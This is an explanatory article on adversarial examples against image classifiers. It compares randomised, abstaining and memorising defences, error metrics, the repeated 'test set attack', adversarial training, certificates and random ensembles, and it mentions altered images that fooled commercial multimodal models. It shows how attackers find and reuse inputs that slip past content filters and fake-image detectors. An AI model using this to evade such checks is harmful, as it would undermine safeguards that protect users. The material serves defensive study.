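# Randomised, abstaining and memorisation-based defences against adversarial examples: how often they still fail

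## What counts as a failure when a classifier is under attack?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Three families of defence change how the classifier answers: one makes it answer partly at random, another lets it refuse to answer, and a third has it store the inputs it receives and treat repeats differently. How often each still fails depends on what counts as a failure, and two common ways of counting can give failure rates that differ a hundredfold on the same classifier.

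### Classifiers and attacks

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph or an e-mail, and assigns it to one of k classes. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used in much of this research, has 10 classes; ImageNet, a larger collection, has 1,000. A neural network classifier turns each input into k probabilities that add up to 1, and its answer is normally the class with the highest probability. Its developers fit the network to labelled examples, freeze it, and measure the natural error rate r, the share of unattacked inputs that it answers wrongly. This rate is a good predictor of the error rate on later inputs only if they come from the same source as the test inputs and are independent of one another. An attacker can break either condition. Goodfellow (2019) pointed out in *A Research Agenda* that most research has dealt with attackers who change the source and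 has neglected those who make one input depend on the last, for instance by repeating it.

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reprints it: after the addition of a pattern too faint to notice, the network's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon". The picture comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who also introduced a fast way of making such patterns. The attacker starts from the loss L, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the true class y. The gradient of L shows, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss. The attacker then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

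x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Later gradient-based attacks take many smaller steps and, after each one, pull the image back inside the permitted limit. The resulting mistakes can be made with high confidence. In one of the 2014 tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. A defence that refuses to answer only when confidence is low can miss such mistakes.

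The attacker must usually stay within an "epsilon-ball", the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range, but may change all 3,072 values in the image at once.

This limit makes experiments comparable, but it describes few real attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a deployed system whose attacker would have to keep the change indistinguishable, and could not find a compelling one. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and people who stream pirated boxing matches visibly crop the picture. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a broader definition, under which even an unaltered photograph is an adversarial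 example if an attacker picked it because the classifier gets it wrong. Small changes are still effective, even against large commercial systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 with slightly altered images in 77 to 82% of cases.

The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly generate adversarial examples against the network as it learns and add them to the training data with their correct labels. This makes the network more accurate under attack but less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 such models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under a standard battery of attacks, they classified 53.44% of the test images correctly on average, and the best model reached 75.28%. That model classified only 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5%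 for the best ordinary network. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design. Bunzel could match 96 of the 98 models with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and the adversarially trained models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than their matches. So adversarial training tends to raise r, which gives an attacker who may send any photograph more images to choose from that the network already misclassifies.

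Attackers also differ in what they know and what they want. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its defence. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, but can still succeed with relatively few queries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong answer.

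*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet both conditions, so when a defence is randomised, it is fair to assume that the attacker knows the distribution of these numbers but cannot predict their values.

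### Four kinds of classifier

A fixed deterministic classifier gives the same answer to the same input every time. Adversarially trained networks are normally of this kind.

A fixed stochastic classifier uses new random numbers for each query, for example by adding noise to every pixel before classifying an image. It may give different answers for the same image, but the probability of each answer stays the same while the classifier is in service. Its failure on an input x is therefore measured by how often it gets x wrong, rather than whether it does. This frequency is called the point error rate, r_x. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, observe that "a set of adversarial examples" loses its meaning for such a classifier, since an altered image can fool it on one draw and fail on the next.

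An abstaining classifier may return no class, because the input triggers a rule or because the network has an extra output that means "no answer". It can be deterministic or stochastic, and it still counts as fixed if its rule never changes. A dynamic classifier changes in response to the queries it has received. In Goodfellow's simplest example, the classifier stores every input and abstains whenever one is repeated.

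### Three ways of counting

Most papers report the share of test inputs on which an attacker can make the classifier fail. The experimenter searches the epsilon-ball around each test image for a change that produces a wrong answer, and counts the images for which the search succeeds. The remaining share is the robust accuracy. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) both define the attack success rate to exclude images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean images and the attack causes errors on a third of those, the attack success rate is 33% and the robust accuracy is 60%.

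Written out for a deterministic classifier f, the share of breakable inputs is

average over test inputs (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1(f(x + δ) ≠ y) ]

where δ is the change and 1(…) equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The maximum stands for an attacker who makes the worst possible change. The average stands for an attacker who has to accept whichever starting image chance provides. Goodfellow objects that the score is therefore not a true worst case. An attacker who can choose the starting image turns the average into a second maximum, and for a deterministic classifier the score then jumps to 1 as soon as a single breakable image exists. For a stochastic classifier it becomes the highest r_x that the attacker can find.

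A network's average attack success rate can hide inputs that are much easier to attack. Jung and Szyller gave a small share of the training images a wrong label, let an adversarially trained network learn it, and then checked whether a change of at most 8/255 would bring back the original label. It did so for 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned, while the ordinary attack success rate on the same network was 36.82%. The test is artificial, since an outside attacker cannot plant labels in the training data, and the gap does not measure how many such weak points occur naturally.

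A second reason to read robust accuracy as optimistic is that finding the worst change exactly is computationally intractable. Experimenters instead use the best attack they have, and a better one can only lower the score. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

Another measure counts queries instead of images. It is the share of the attacker's m inputs that the classifier answers wrongly. If the attacker may resend known mistakes, this share is called the error rate under repetition, r̃. The choice of whether to count repeats matters a great deal. Sharad and colleagues score an attacker by successes out of N submissions but accept only one submission per starting image, because otherwise the attacker could earn credit repeatedly by changing a few pixels of a successful image. This rule is sensible for comparing defences,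 but a real attacker doesn't have to follow it.

The remaining count is the chance of at least one success in N attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which climbs towards 1 for any p above zero. Tests of language models commonly work this way, counting an attack as successful if any one of the generated answers is harmful. The count is sensitive to errors in the scoring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined evaluations in which another language model judges the answers, and found that an attack which simply samples many times looked like the strongest in one comparison and turned out to be the weakest after a correction for the judge's false alarms. Too few random trials mislead in the other direction. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion uses: a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance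 of catching it.

An invented example shows how the three counts differ. Two classifiers are tested on 1,000 images, each with the strongest permitted change already applied. The deterministic classifier always gets the same 10 images wrong and the other 990 right. The stochastic classifier has a point error rate of 1% on every image.

| Measure | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images broken, one try each | 1% | about 1% |
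| Share of queries answered wrongly, when the attacker may repeat any image | close to 100% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one wrong answer in 300 tries with one given image | 1% | 95% |

The deterministic and stochastic classifiers both have a robust accuracy of 99% on the usual benchmark. If an attacker can repeat images, they can find one of the ten that the deterministic classifier gets wrong and keep sending it, which makes almost every later answer wrong. The stochastic classifier's error rate stays at 1% under the same attack. But the stochastic classifier does worse when each attacker has only a single image. Nearly all such attackers succeed against it within 300 tries, while 99 in 100 never succeed against the deterministic one. If an attacker needs only one success and can try 300 different images, the chance of success is above 95% against either classifier.

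### Which count suits which use

The natural measure of failure for a spam filter is the share of queries it answers wrongly, because one advertisement in an inbox does little harm and the sender's profit depends on how many get through. Bulk mail is also repetitive, so the count should include repeated messages.

A face-recognition door lock fails if it opens even once to the wrong person, so the right measure is the chance of at least one success in N attempts. But N is hard to determine. Goodfellow describes a secure building where a guard photographs each visitor and an intruder wears glasses printed with an adversarial pattern. Every failed attempt risks arrest, so N is close to 1, and the share of people for whom the glasses work is a fair estimate of the risk. If the intruders can buy the same recognition system and rehearse at home, N has no practical limit. The share of people for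 whom the glasses work still matters a little, because the intruders' organisation has to find someone with both the right face and the skills for the job. A thief with a stolen phone can also keep trying, unless the phone limits the number of attempts.

How to measure a content filter's failures depends on what the attacker needs to publish. Somebody who wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person must keep that person recognisable, so the share of breakable images estimates the chance that a given picture can get past the filter. A troll who would accept any objectionable image can try thousands, as can a propagandist facing a detector of faked photographs. Goodfellow's detector is 99% accurate on random samples, but the propagandist can upload candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones pass, and spread one of those, which is more credible for having passed the detector.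 For these attackers, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success in N attempts, where N is large and the attacker can choose any starting image.

### When a refusal is itself a failure

All three measures count an abstention as neither right nor wrong. Whether that is fair depends on what happens next. A spam filter can treat every message on which it abstains as spam, which blocks the spammer but also blocks any genuine messages in that group. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important e-mail is worse than letting an advertisement in. A lock that stays shut when its classifier abstains keeps out intruders but inconveniences the rightful owner. A car keeps moving towards the junction when its sign classifier abstains, so the abstention is harmless only if the rest of the car can cope with an unreadable sign.

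When a classifier refuses to decide, the decision often passes to a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that sent the inputs it was unsure about to security analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such inputs.

Some attackers want a classifier to refuse inputs. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish integrity violations, in which the attacker makes a system produce wrong predictions, from availability breakdowns, in which the attacker keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. Abstaining on anything suspicious can help an attacker cause an availability breakdown. A classifier that refused every input would make no errors but would be useless, so an abstaining classifier's error rate means little without the share of ordinary inputs it refuses.

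## Why does a rare mistake become a constant one when inputs can be repeated?

A classifier that gets nearly every ordinary input right can still have an error rate under repetition, r̃, close to 100%, because an attacker who finds one mistake can keep sending it. In the test set attack, the attacker finds a mistake by sending ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which requires no altered images and no knowledge of the network. Gilmer and colleagues proposed this attack as a litmus test for published defences. Every defence they surveyed failed, because every one made some errors on unaltered test images. A month earlier, Goodfellow (2018) had used the same name in a conference lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, for an attacker who also repeats the mistake at every later opportunity.

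### The attack on a fixed deterministic classifier

The attacker needs ordinary inputs whose correct classes they know, such as labelled photographs, and a way to see the classifier's answers. They send the photographs one at a time until an answer is wrong. They can then resend that photograph and get a wrong answer every time.

If a classifier's error rate is r, an attacker who picks photographs at random needs 1/r tries on average to find the first mistake. Goodfellow gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier with r = 0.02 and an attacker who may send 10,000 queries, the number of images in the test set. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 tries and repeats it for the remaining 9,950 queries. Counting the first mistake, 9,951 of the answers are wrong, or 99.51%, while other users still get the right answer 98% of the time.

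Goodfellow's general formula for an attacker with m queries is

r̃ = (m − 1/r) / m

In the example this comes to 99.50% rather than 99.51%, because the formula leaves out the first mistake. For any r above zero, r̃ approaches 1 as m grows, so an attacker can exploit the classifier more fully the longer it stays in use.

### Correcting the formula

Goodfellow also uses the formula in reverse. To keep r̃ down to 5% over 10,000 queries, the first mistake would have to take 9,500 queries on average, so r would be 1/9,500, or roughly 0.0001. This estimate is ten times too high. The formula assumes that every attacker waits the average time for a first mistake, but waiting times vary widely, and long waits do not offset short ones. An attacker who finds a mistake on the 1,000th query gets 9,001 wrong answers. An attacker who would have needed 30,000 queries gets none, but the formula in effect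 counts this as minus 20,000. When r is below 1/m, the formula gives a negative error rate.

The exact expectation is not much harder to work out. The classifier answers query number j wrongly if the attacker has found a mistake by then, and the probability of that is 1 − (1 − r)^j. Averaging over all m queries and summing the geometric series gives

r̃ = (1/m) · Σⱼ [1 − (1 − r)^j] = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m) / (rm)

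where j runs from 1 to m. For r = 0.0001 and m = 10,000, the product rm is 1 and (1 − r)^m is 0.3679, so

r̃ = 1 − 0.9999 × 0.6321 / 1 ≈ 0.368

The attacker therefore gets wrong answers to about 37% of queries, not 5%. The table compares the two calculations for m = 10,000.

| Natural error rate r | Average tries to first mistake | Goodfellow's formula | Exact r̃ | Attackers who never find a mistake |
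|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 99.50% | 99.51% | almost none |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90.00% | 90.01% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | −900% | 4.8% | 90.5% |

For attackers to get wrong answers to 5% of their queries on average, r must be about 0.00001, or one error in some 97,000 inputs. At that rate, about nine in ten attackers never find a mistake, and the rest get wrong answers to roughly half of their queries.

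When rm is well below 1, r̃ is about rm/2, because the attacker finds a mistake with probability rm and, on average, finds it halfway through. When rm is well above 1, r̃ is about 1 − 1/(rm). The correction strengthens Goodfellow's case, since a fixed deterministic classifier has to be ten times more accurate than the original estimate implied. Goodfellow already thought an error rate of 0.0001 was unachievable for many tasks, because some inputs are too ambiguous for any classifier.

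### Why adversarial training and certificates do not help

Adversarial training protects the neighbourhood of images that the network already classifies correctly, but the test set attack uses unaltered images that the network gets wrong. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's compilation has an error rate r of 6.4% on unaltered images, so an attacker needs about 16 tries to find a mistake. The best ordinary network has an r of 0.5%, which raises that to about 200 tries. On ImageNet, the 30 adversarially trained models that Bunzel lists misclassify 26.9% of unaltered images on average, so an attacker needs fewer than four tries. Across four benchmarks, Bunzel found only two adversarially trained models that were more accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, both by about 0.4 percentage points.

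How much this matters depends on the number of queries. With 10,000 queries, the exact formula gives an r̃ of 99.9% for the robust CIFAR-10 model and 98.0% for the ordinary one, and neither would be usable. With 100 queries, the figures are 85% and 22%. Adversarial training therefore does the most harm where a limit on queries would otherwise give some protection. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile also depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. In one ImageNet comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reprint, a defended model was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of its inputs had small adversarial changes. A stronger attack on the defended model would raise that threshold.

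Certified robustness replaces experiments with proof. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a given distance of x, so no future attack can overturn it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, obtain such guarantees by limiting how fast the network's output can change. Suppose a two-class network computes a score f(x) and answers according to its sign. If the score can change by at most K per unit of distance, then no input closer to x than

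|f(x)| / K

can flip the answer. Their largest CIFAR-10 model classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly. For 81.7% of all test images, the answer is correct and has a certificate at their smallest radius, 36/255, a limit on the overall distance between the images rather than on each pixel.

The certificate guarantees a constant answer, which may be wrong. The CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 7.3% of unaltered images, so an attacker needs about 14 tries to find the first mistake. The best ImageNet model of Hu and colleagues has an error rate r of 43%, so the first mistake takes two or three tries. The formula for the radius also doesn't depend on the correct class. If the network scores a wrong class clearly above the others, it is provably wrong about every image within that radius. If the defender blocks exact repeats, the attacker can send slightly different images from within the radius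 instead.

Adversarial training and certificates address attackers who change where the inputs come from, so Goodfellow does not conclude that they are useless. A complete defence would have to deal with both that change and repeated inputs.

### Fewer errors, or a classifier that changes?

Gilmer and colleagues respond to the test set attack by asking developers to reduce both the natural error rate and the volume of errors, meaning the size of the region of possible inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They argue that defenders seldom know what an attacker will try, and that a classifier that is wrong over a larger region should be easier to attack by any method. They recommend treating any increase in test error as a loss of security.

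Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave the argument about volume a mathematical form. They add random noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image and measure μ, the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

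d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away. So a 1% error rate on large random changes implies an error more than 20 times closer than those changes. Ford and colleagues found that neural networks come close to this relationship. They also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier: if μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within d of an error.

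This is good evidence that errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples are linked. It also shows that distance grows slowly as errors become rarer. Cutting the error rate μ from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance d, from 0.23 to 0.48.

Goodfellow co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues but dissented in a separate subsection, arguing that volume is usually the wrong thing to measure. The fast gradient method of 2014 turns each image into one altered image. These altered images are single points with no volume, yet most of them fool an undefended network, and an attacker can calculate exactly where they are. Goodfellow thinks it matters more whether attackers can find an error easily and use it repeatedly. The 2019 article goes further and calls any fixed model a "sitting duck", even one that answers partly at random. It recommends classifiers that keep changing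 after deployment, for instance by remembering the inputs they have received.

Much of this disagreement depends on the size of rm. Suppose developers cut r from 0.02 to 0.002. For an attacker with 10,000 queries, r̃ falls only from 99.5% to 95.0%, but for an attacker with ten it falls almost tenfold, from 10.4% to 1.1%. Gilmer and colleagues consider attackers with few queries, such as a user whom a social media site bans after the first prohibited upload. Goodfellow is mainly concerned with m growing without limit, and in that case the argument against fixed deterministic classifiers is hard to refute. Gilmer and colleagues also cite a result that supports it. On an artificial dataset, an attacker who searched deliberately could reliably find errors in a model whose test error rate was below one in 100 million.

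*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) disputes the premise that lower test accuracy makes a model less secure. It argues that designers know the test accuracy in advance and can plan for it, so the real concern should be behaviour in service that differs from behaviour in testing. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, since a car designed to cope with 2% of signs being unreadable may well be safe. But a classifier that was wrong 2% of the time in testing and is wrong 99.5% of the time for an attacker clearly behaves differently in service. The same paper mentions accuracy losses of 4 to 10 percentage points on fresh images from the same source, which would let an attacker find the first mistake sooner than the published r suggests.

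### When can an attacker repeat an input?

An attacker first searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong, then repeats it. A defender can make either step harder. At Goodfellow's guarded entrance, the risk of arrest makes searching harder, but intruders who have already found such an input on their own copy of the classifier get wrong answers from the first live query onwards.

An attacker may need only a similar classifier to find inputs that fool the target. Goodfellow's lecture reprints results from Liu and colleagues, who altered photographs to fool four networks at once and then tested them on a fifth that they hadn't used to make the alterations. The fifth network classified at most 6% of the photographs correctly, whichever network was left out.

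Phones limit how many faces an attacker can try. Apple allows five failed face matches before the device asks for a passcode, and puts the chance that a random person's face unlocks it below one in a million. Five different strangers would together have less than about a five in a million chance of unlocking it. But the limit applies only to failures, so a sibling whose face passes can unlock the phone again and again. Apple says that false matches are more likely for siblings who look like the owner.

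Goodfellow's hypothetical detector of faked images was 99% accurate, so a propagandist would need around 100 uploads to find a fake that passes. Real detectors do far worse on the fakes in circulation. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or edited images from news reports, fact-checking sites and social media, together with 638 genuine photographs. Ten specialised visual detectors caught 27.6% of the fakes on average, so a typical fake has a better than even chance of passing on its first upload. Gemini-3.8-Flash, which best balanced catching fakes with accepting genuine photographs, caught 60%. One detector caught 66.5% but also flagged about half of the genuine photographs.

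The benchmark contains only documented fakes, so its figures may not hold for all fakes. But its images are a fair stand-in for a test set attack, because Yu and colleagues did not select them for their ability to fool detectors. On 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the 24 systems tested output "real". A propagandist who finds an image that passes one detector therefore has a good chance of getting it past others.

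Public checking tools make it easier to test a file privately before publishing it. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported that Google had opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026. The tool looks only for hidden watermarks from a number of AI companies.

Goodfellow recommends limiting the number of queries because ordinary users rarely need many. Such limits help less when attackers can get round them. An attacker with 100 anonymous accounts and ten queries on each has 1,000 tries, and a mistake found using one account works for all of them.

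### Why targeted attacks are harder

An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer must keep searching until the classifier gives it. Goodfellow suggests estimating the rate of such mistakes roughly by dividing r by k, the number of classes. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with r = 0.02, the rate becomes 0.002 and the average search grows from 50 tries to 500. Over 10,000 queries, the attacker still gets the desired answer on 95% of them. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, even the best ordinary network in Bunzel's compilation has an r of 9%, which gives a targeted rate of 0.00009. The search then takes about 11,000 tries on average, and by the exact formula the attacker gets the desired answer on 34% of 10,000 queries.

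Real errors are spread unevenly over the classes. A network is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a lorry, so some target classes are much easier to reach than r/k suggests and others much harder. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence counts as a class, a search through ordinary recordings has almost no chance of finding one that the system wrongly transcribes as a chosen sentence. An attacker who can alter the recordings need not rely on natural errors.

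Having many classes doesn't protect a classifier when any error is enough for the attacker. It does help when a building admits only listed people, because an intruder must be mistaken for somebody on the list. Gilmer and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which cameras look for members of a banned group and the group needs to get any one member inside. That member only has to avoid recognition, so being mistaken for any harmless stranger is enough.

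## Can choosing answers at random lower the failure rate?

Choosing answers at random lowers the success rate of the test set attack, but not below a limit that Goodfellow derived from a simple property of probabilities.

### The one-half floor

Let p_y be the probability that a stochastic classifier gives the true class y for an input x, so that r_x = 1 − p_y. If y is not the single most probable answer, some wrong class j has a probability p_j that is at least as high. The two cannot add up to more than 1, so

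2p_y ≤ p_y + p_j ≤ 1, and therefore r_x ≥ 1/2

If a wrong class is more probable than the true class, r_x is above 50%. It equals 50% only in a tie where the true class and one wrong class each have a probability of 50%. If ten classes tie, r_x is 90%.

An attacker who finds an input whose most probable answer is wrong, and keeps sending it, gets a wrong answer at least half the time in the long run. Randomness can therefore reduce r̃ from nearly 100% to 50% at best, unless the most probable answer is correct for every input the attacker can send. The reduction may be much smaller, because r_x is close to 1 if a network is wrong about a photograph and the added noise hardly ever changes its answer.

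The floor is lower for a targeted attack. When the target class is the most probable of k classes, its probability is at least 1/k, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. A classifier reaches this floor only by choosing all k classes with equal probability, which makes r_x equal to 1 − 1/k. With more than two classes, no classifier can reach the targeted and untargeted floors on the same input.

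Even when the most probable answer is correct, r_x can be large. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the true class 12% and each of the others a little under 10%. Its most probable answer is right, but it chooses a wrong answer 88% of the time, so this input is more useful to an attacker than a two-way tie. Developers who measure only how often the most probable answer is correct would miss this.

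The attacker also has more work to do than in the simplest test set attack, because the first mistake may have been a fluke. Suppose a classifier is wrong 1% of the time on 98% of photographs and 60% of the time on the rest. About 45% of first mistakes then come from photographs that the classifier nearly always gets right. The attacker therefore has to estimate r_x for each misclassified photograph. Ten more queries are usually enough here, since they produce six wrong answers on average if r_x is 60% and 0.1 if it is 1%. The whole search takes about 100 queries. The attacker then has to decide whether to use that photograph or look for one with a higher r_x. A white-box attacker can do all of this on a private copy of the classifier.

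### A coin toss between two classifiers

So far the attacker has chosen the starting image. Most theory on randomisation instead assumes that the attacker is given a random image and can change it slightly. In that setting, choosing answers at random can help for a different reason.

In a hypothetical example, two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, both label a photograph correctly. One permitted change, δ₁, fools only f₁, another, δ₂, fools only f₂, and none fools both.

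| | Defender uses f₁ | Defender uses f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker applies δ₁ | wrong answer | right answer |
| Attacker applies δ₂ | right answer | wrong answer |

If the defender always uses f₁, an attacker who knows this applies δ₁ and succeeds every time, and always using f₂ is just as bad. If the defender uses f₁ with probability q, the attacker targets the likelier classifier and succeeds with probability max(q, 1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1/2. Choosing by a fair coin toss therefore halves the attacker's success rate, even if the attacker knows about the coin, as long as they cannot see how it lands. An attacker who needs only one success and may resend the image still succeeds after two tries on average.

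Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, turned this idea into a theorem. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker then picks a change for every possible input. The theorem covers problems with two classes and attackers who do not randomise. It also assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty for each input they alter, which is either a fixed λ between 0 and 1 or proportional to the size of the change.

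Under these assumptions, there is no pair of a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack in which each is the best reply to the other. Once the defender has adapted to one attack, a different attack works better. Pinot and colleagues also show how to improve on any deterministic classifier h₁. The defender finds the best attack on h₁, then finds the classifier h₂ that does best against that attack, and chooses at random between h₁ and h₂. With a fixed penalty λ per altered input, this mixture has a strictly lower penalised error than h₁ if the defender uses h₁ with a probability q above both λ and 1 − λ.

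The argument depends on λ, the penalty the attacker incurs for altering an input. Adding h₂ exposes some inputs on which h₁ was safe, but attacks on them succeed only with probability 1 − q, which is less than λ, so the attacker does not attack them. Attacks on h₁ now succeed with probability q instead of 1. The gain on any one input is at most 1 − q, which is less than λ, so the theorem guarantees very little when λ is close to zero.

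### Do random mixtures of networks work?

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first adversarially and the second, using ordinary training, on adversarial examples against the first. The mixture chose between them at random, using the first with 80% probability and the second with 20%. Under attack at 8/255, it classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images it was slightly less accurate, at 80% compared with 83%.

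This gain disappeared under a better attack. Attacks on randomised defences usually follow the gradient of the average loss over all random outcomes. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this can fail even when the defence is easy to fool. In the coin-toss example, the average direction may be a compromise between δ₁ and δ₂ that fools neither classifier. Their attack takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each network, it pushes the image towards the nearest wrong answer and keeps the change unless it raises the mixture's expected accuracy.

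They rebuilt the defence with five network designs. For the smallest, robust accuracy was 61.1% under the usual attack but 40.7% under the new one, below the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the mixture did worse than the single network for all five designs, and the best policy was to use the first network every time.

A year later the same researchers explained why. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool f₁ and f₂, and let s be the share in the coin-toss position, where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with one change. Mixing helps if and only if

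s > |η₁ − η₂|

The best mixture is then always half and half, and its error under attack is

½ (η₁ + η₂ − s)

The result holds for any number of classes and any closed and bounded set of permitted changes. It assumes that the attacker faces no penalty, knows the probabilities and always finds the worst change. For example, if η₁ is 50%, η₂ is 54% and s is 10%, the mixture has an error of 47%. If s were 3%, the error would be 50.5%, and the defender would do better using f₁ alone.

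In Pinot and colleagues' mixture, an attacker can fool the second network on every image, so η₂ is 100%. Since s can't be larger than η₁, the formula gives an error of at least 50%. The reported accuracy of 55% was therefore impossible, given that the first network was only 42% accurate under attack. The attack used to measure the mixture's accuracy was too weak.

In principle, larger mixtures can lower the error further. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if M classifiers have errors under attack of η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, no mixture of them can have an error under attack below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on up to η_M/M. If an attacker can fool each of five networks on 58% of images, mixing them could bring the error down to 11.6%, but only if no single change ever fooled two of them. Real networks are far from this, because a change that fools one often fools others.

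Dbouk and Shanbhag tried to make the networks fail in different ways by training each new one on attacks against the whole mixture so far. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.0% to 47.4% with five small networks, and from 48.7% to 52.1% with four larger ones. A deterministic combination of four networks of the larger design scored 52.2%, so randomising mainly saved computation, since the random mixture runs only one network per query instead of all four.

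### When a deterministic classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the coin-toss argument to mixtures of any number of classifiers. For each input, they add up the probabilities of all the classifiers that the attacker could fool individually. They then subtract the largest total probability that a single change can fool at once. The difference is the "matching penny gap", after a game in which one player wins by matching the other's coin. The mixture's error under attack is

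average error of its members − average matching penny gap

In an example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, choosing a classifier at random lowers the error from 100% to zero against an attacker who knows everything except the random draw. The example uses infinitely many linear classifiers, whose boundaries each touch the epsilon-ball around the same input at a different point. An attacker can fool any one of them by moving the input to the point where its boundary touches the ball, but no change fools more than one. If the boundaries are parallel instead, a change that fools one vulnerable classifier can fool every other vulnerable one, and choosing at random doesn't help.

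These gains are relative to the classifiers in the mixture, and a defender who may use other classifiers can sometimes do just as well without randomness. In another example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, with four data points and two classes, no linear classifier has an error under attack below 1/3, while a coin toss between the two best has an error of 1/4. The same pair can also be combined deterministically in two ways. One combination answers "class 1" if either classifier does, and the other only if both do. Their errors under attack average 1/4, so at least one of them is as good as the coin toss.

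The same reasoning applies to every stochastic classifier with two classes. Let h(x) be the probability that it answers "class 1". The classifier could produce its answers by drawing a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering "class 1" whenever h(x) exceeds t. Whatever the threshold, an attacker who wants "class 1" does best by pushing h(x) as high as possible. Randomising over thresholds therefore gives the defender no matching penny gap, and the stochastic classifier's error is at least the average error over all fixed thresholds. So at least one fixed threshold must do at least as well as the stochastic classifier.

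The theorem assumes that the defender can build and run the threshold classifier, which for a mixture of M networks usually means running all M. Randomising over finitely many classifiers gains nothing if the original collection is closed under union and intersection, meaning that the union and intersection of any two members' "class 1" regions are also "class 1" regions of members. The collection of linear classifiers does not have this property. The theorem fails with more than two classes, so it does not cover CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note an example by Trillos and colleagues in which the best stochastic classifier strictly beats every deterministic one.

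Both the mixture and the threshold results also concern averages over randomly chosen images, so they do not cover the test set attack, in which the attacker picks one image and repeats it. Under that attack, even with two classes, a deterministic threshold classifier with a single mistake has an r̃ close to 100%, while the stochastic classifier it replaces may stay near 50%.

### Adding noise to the input

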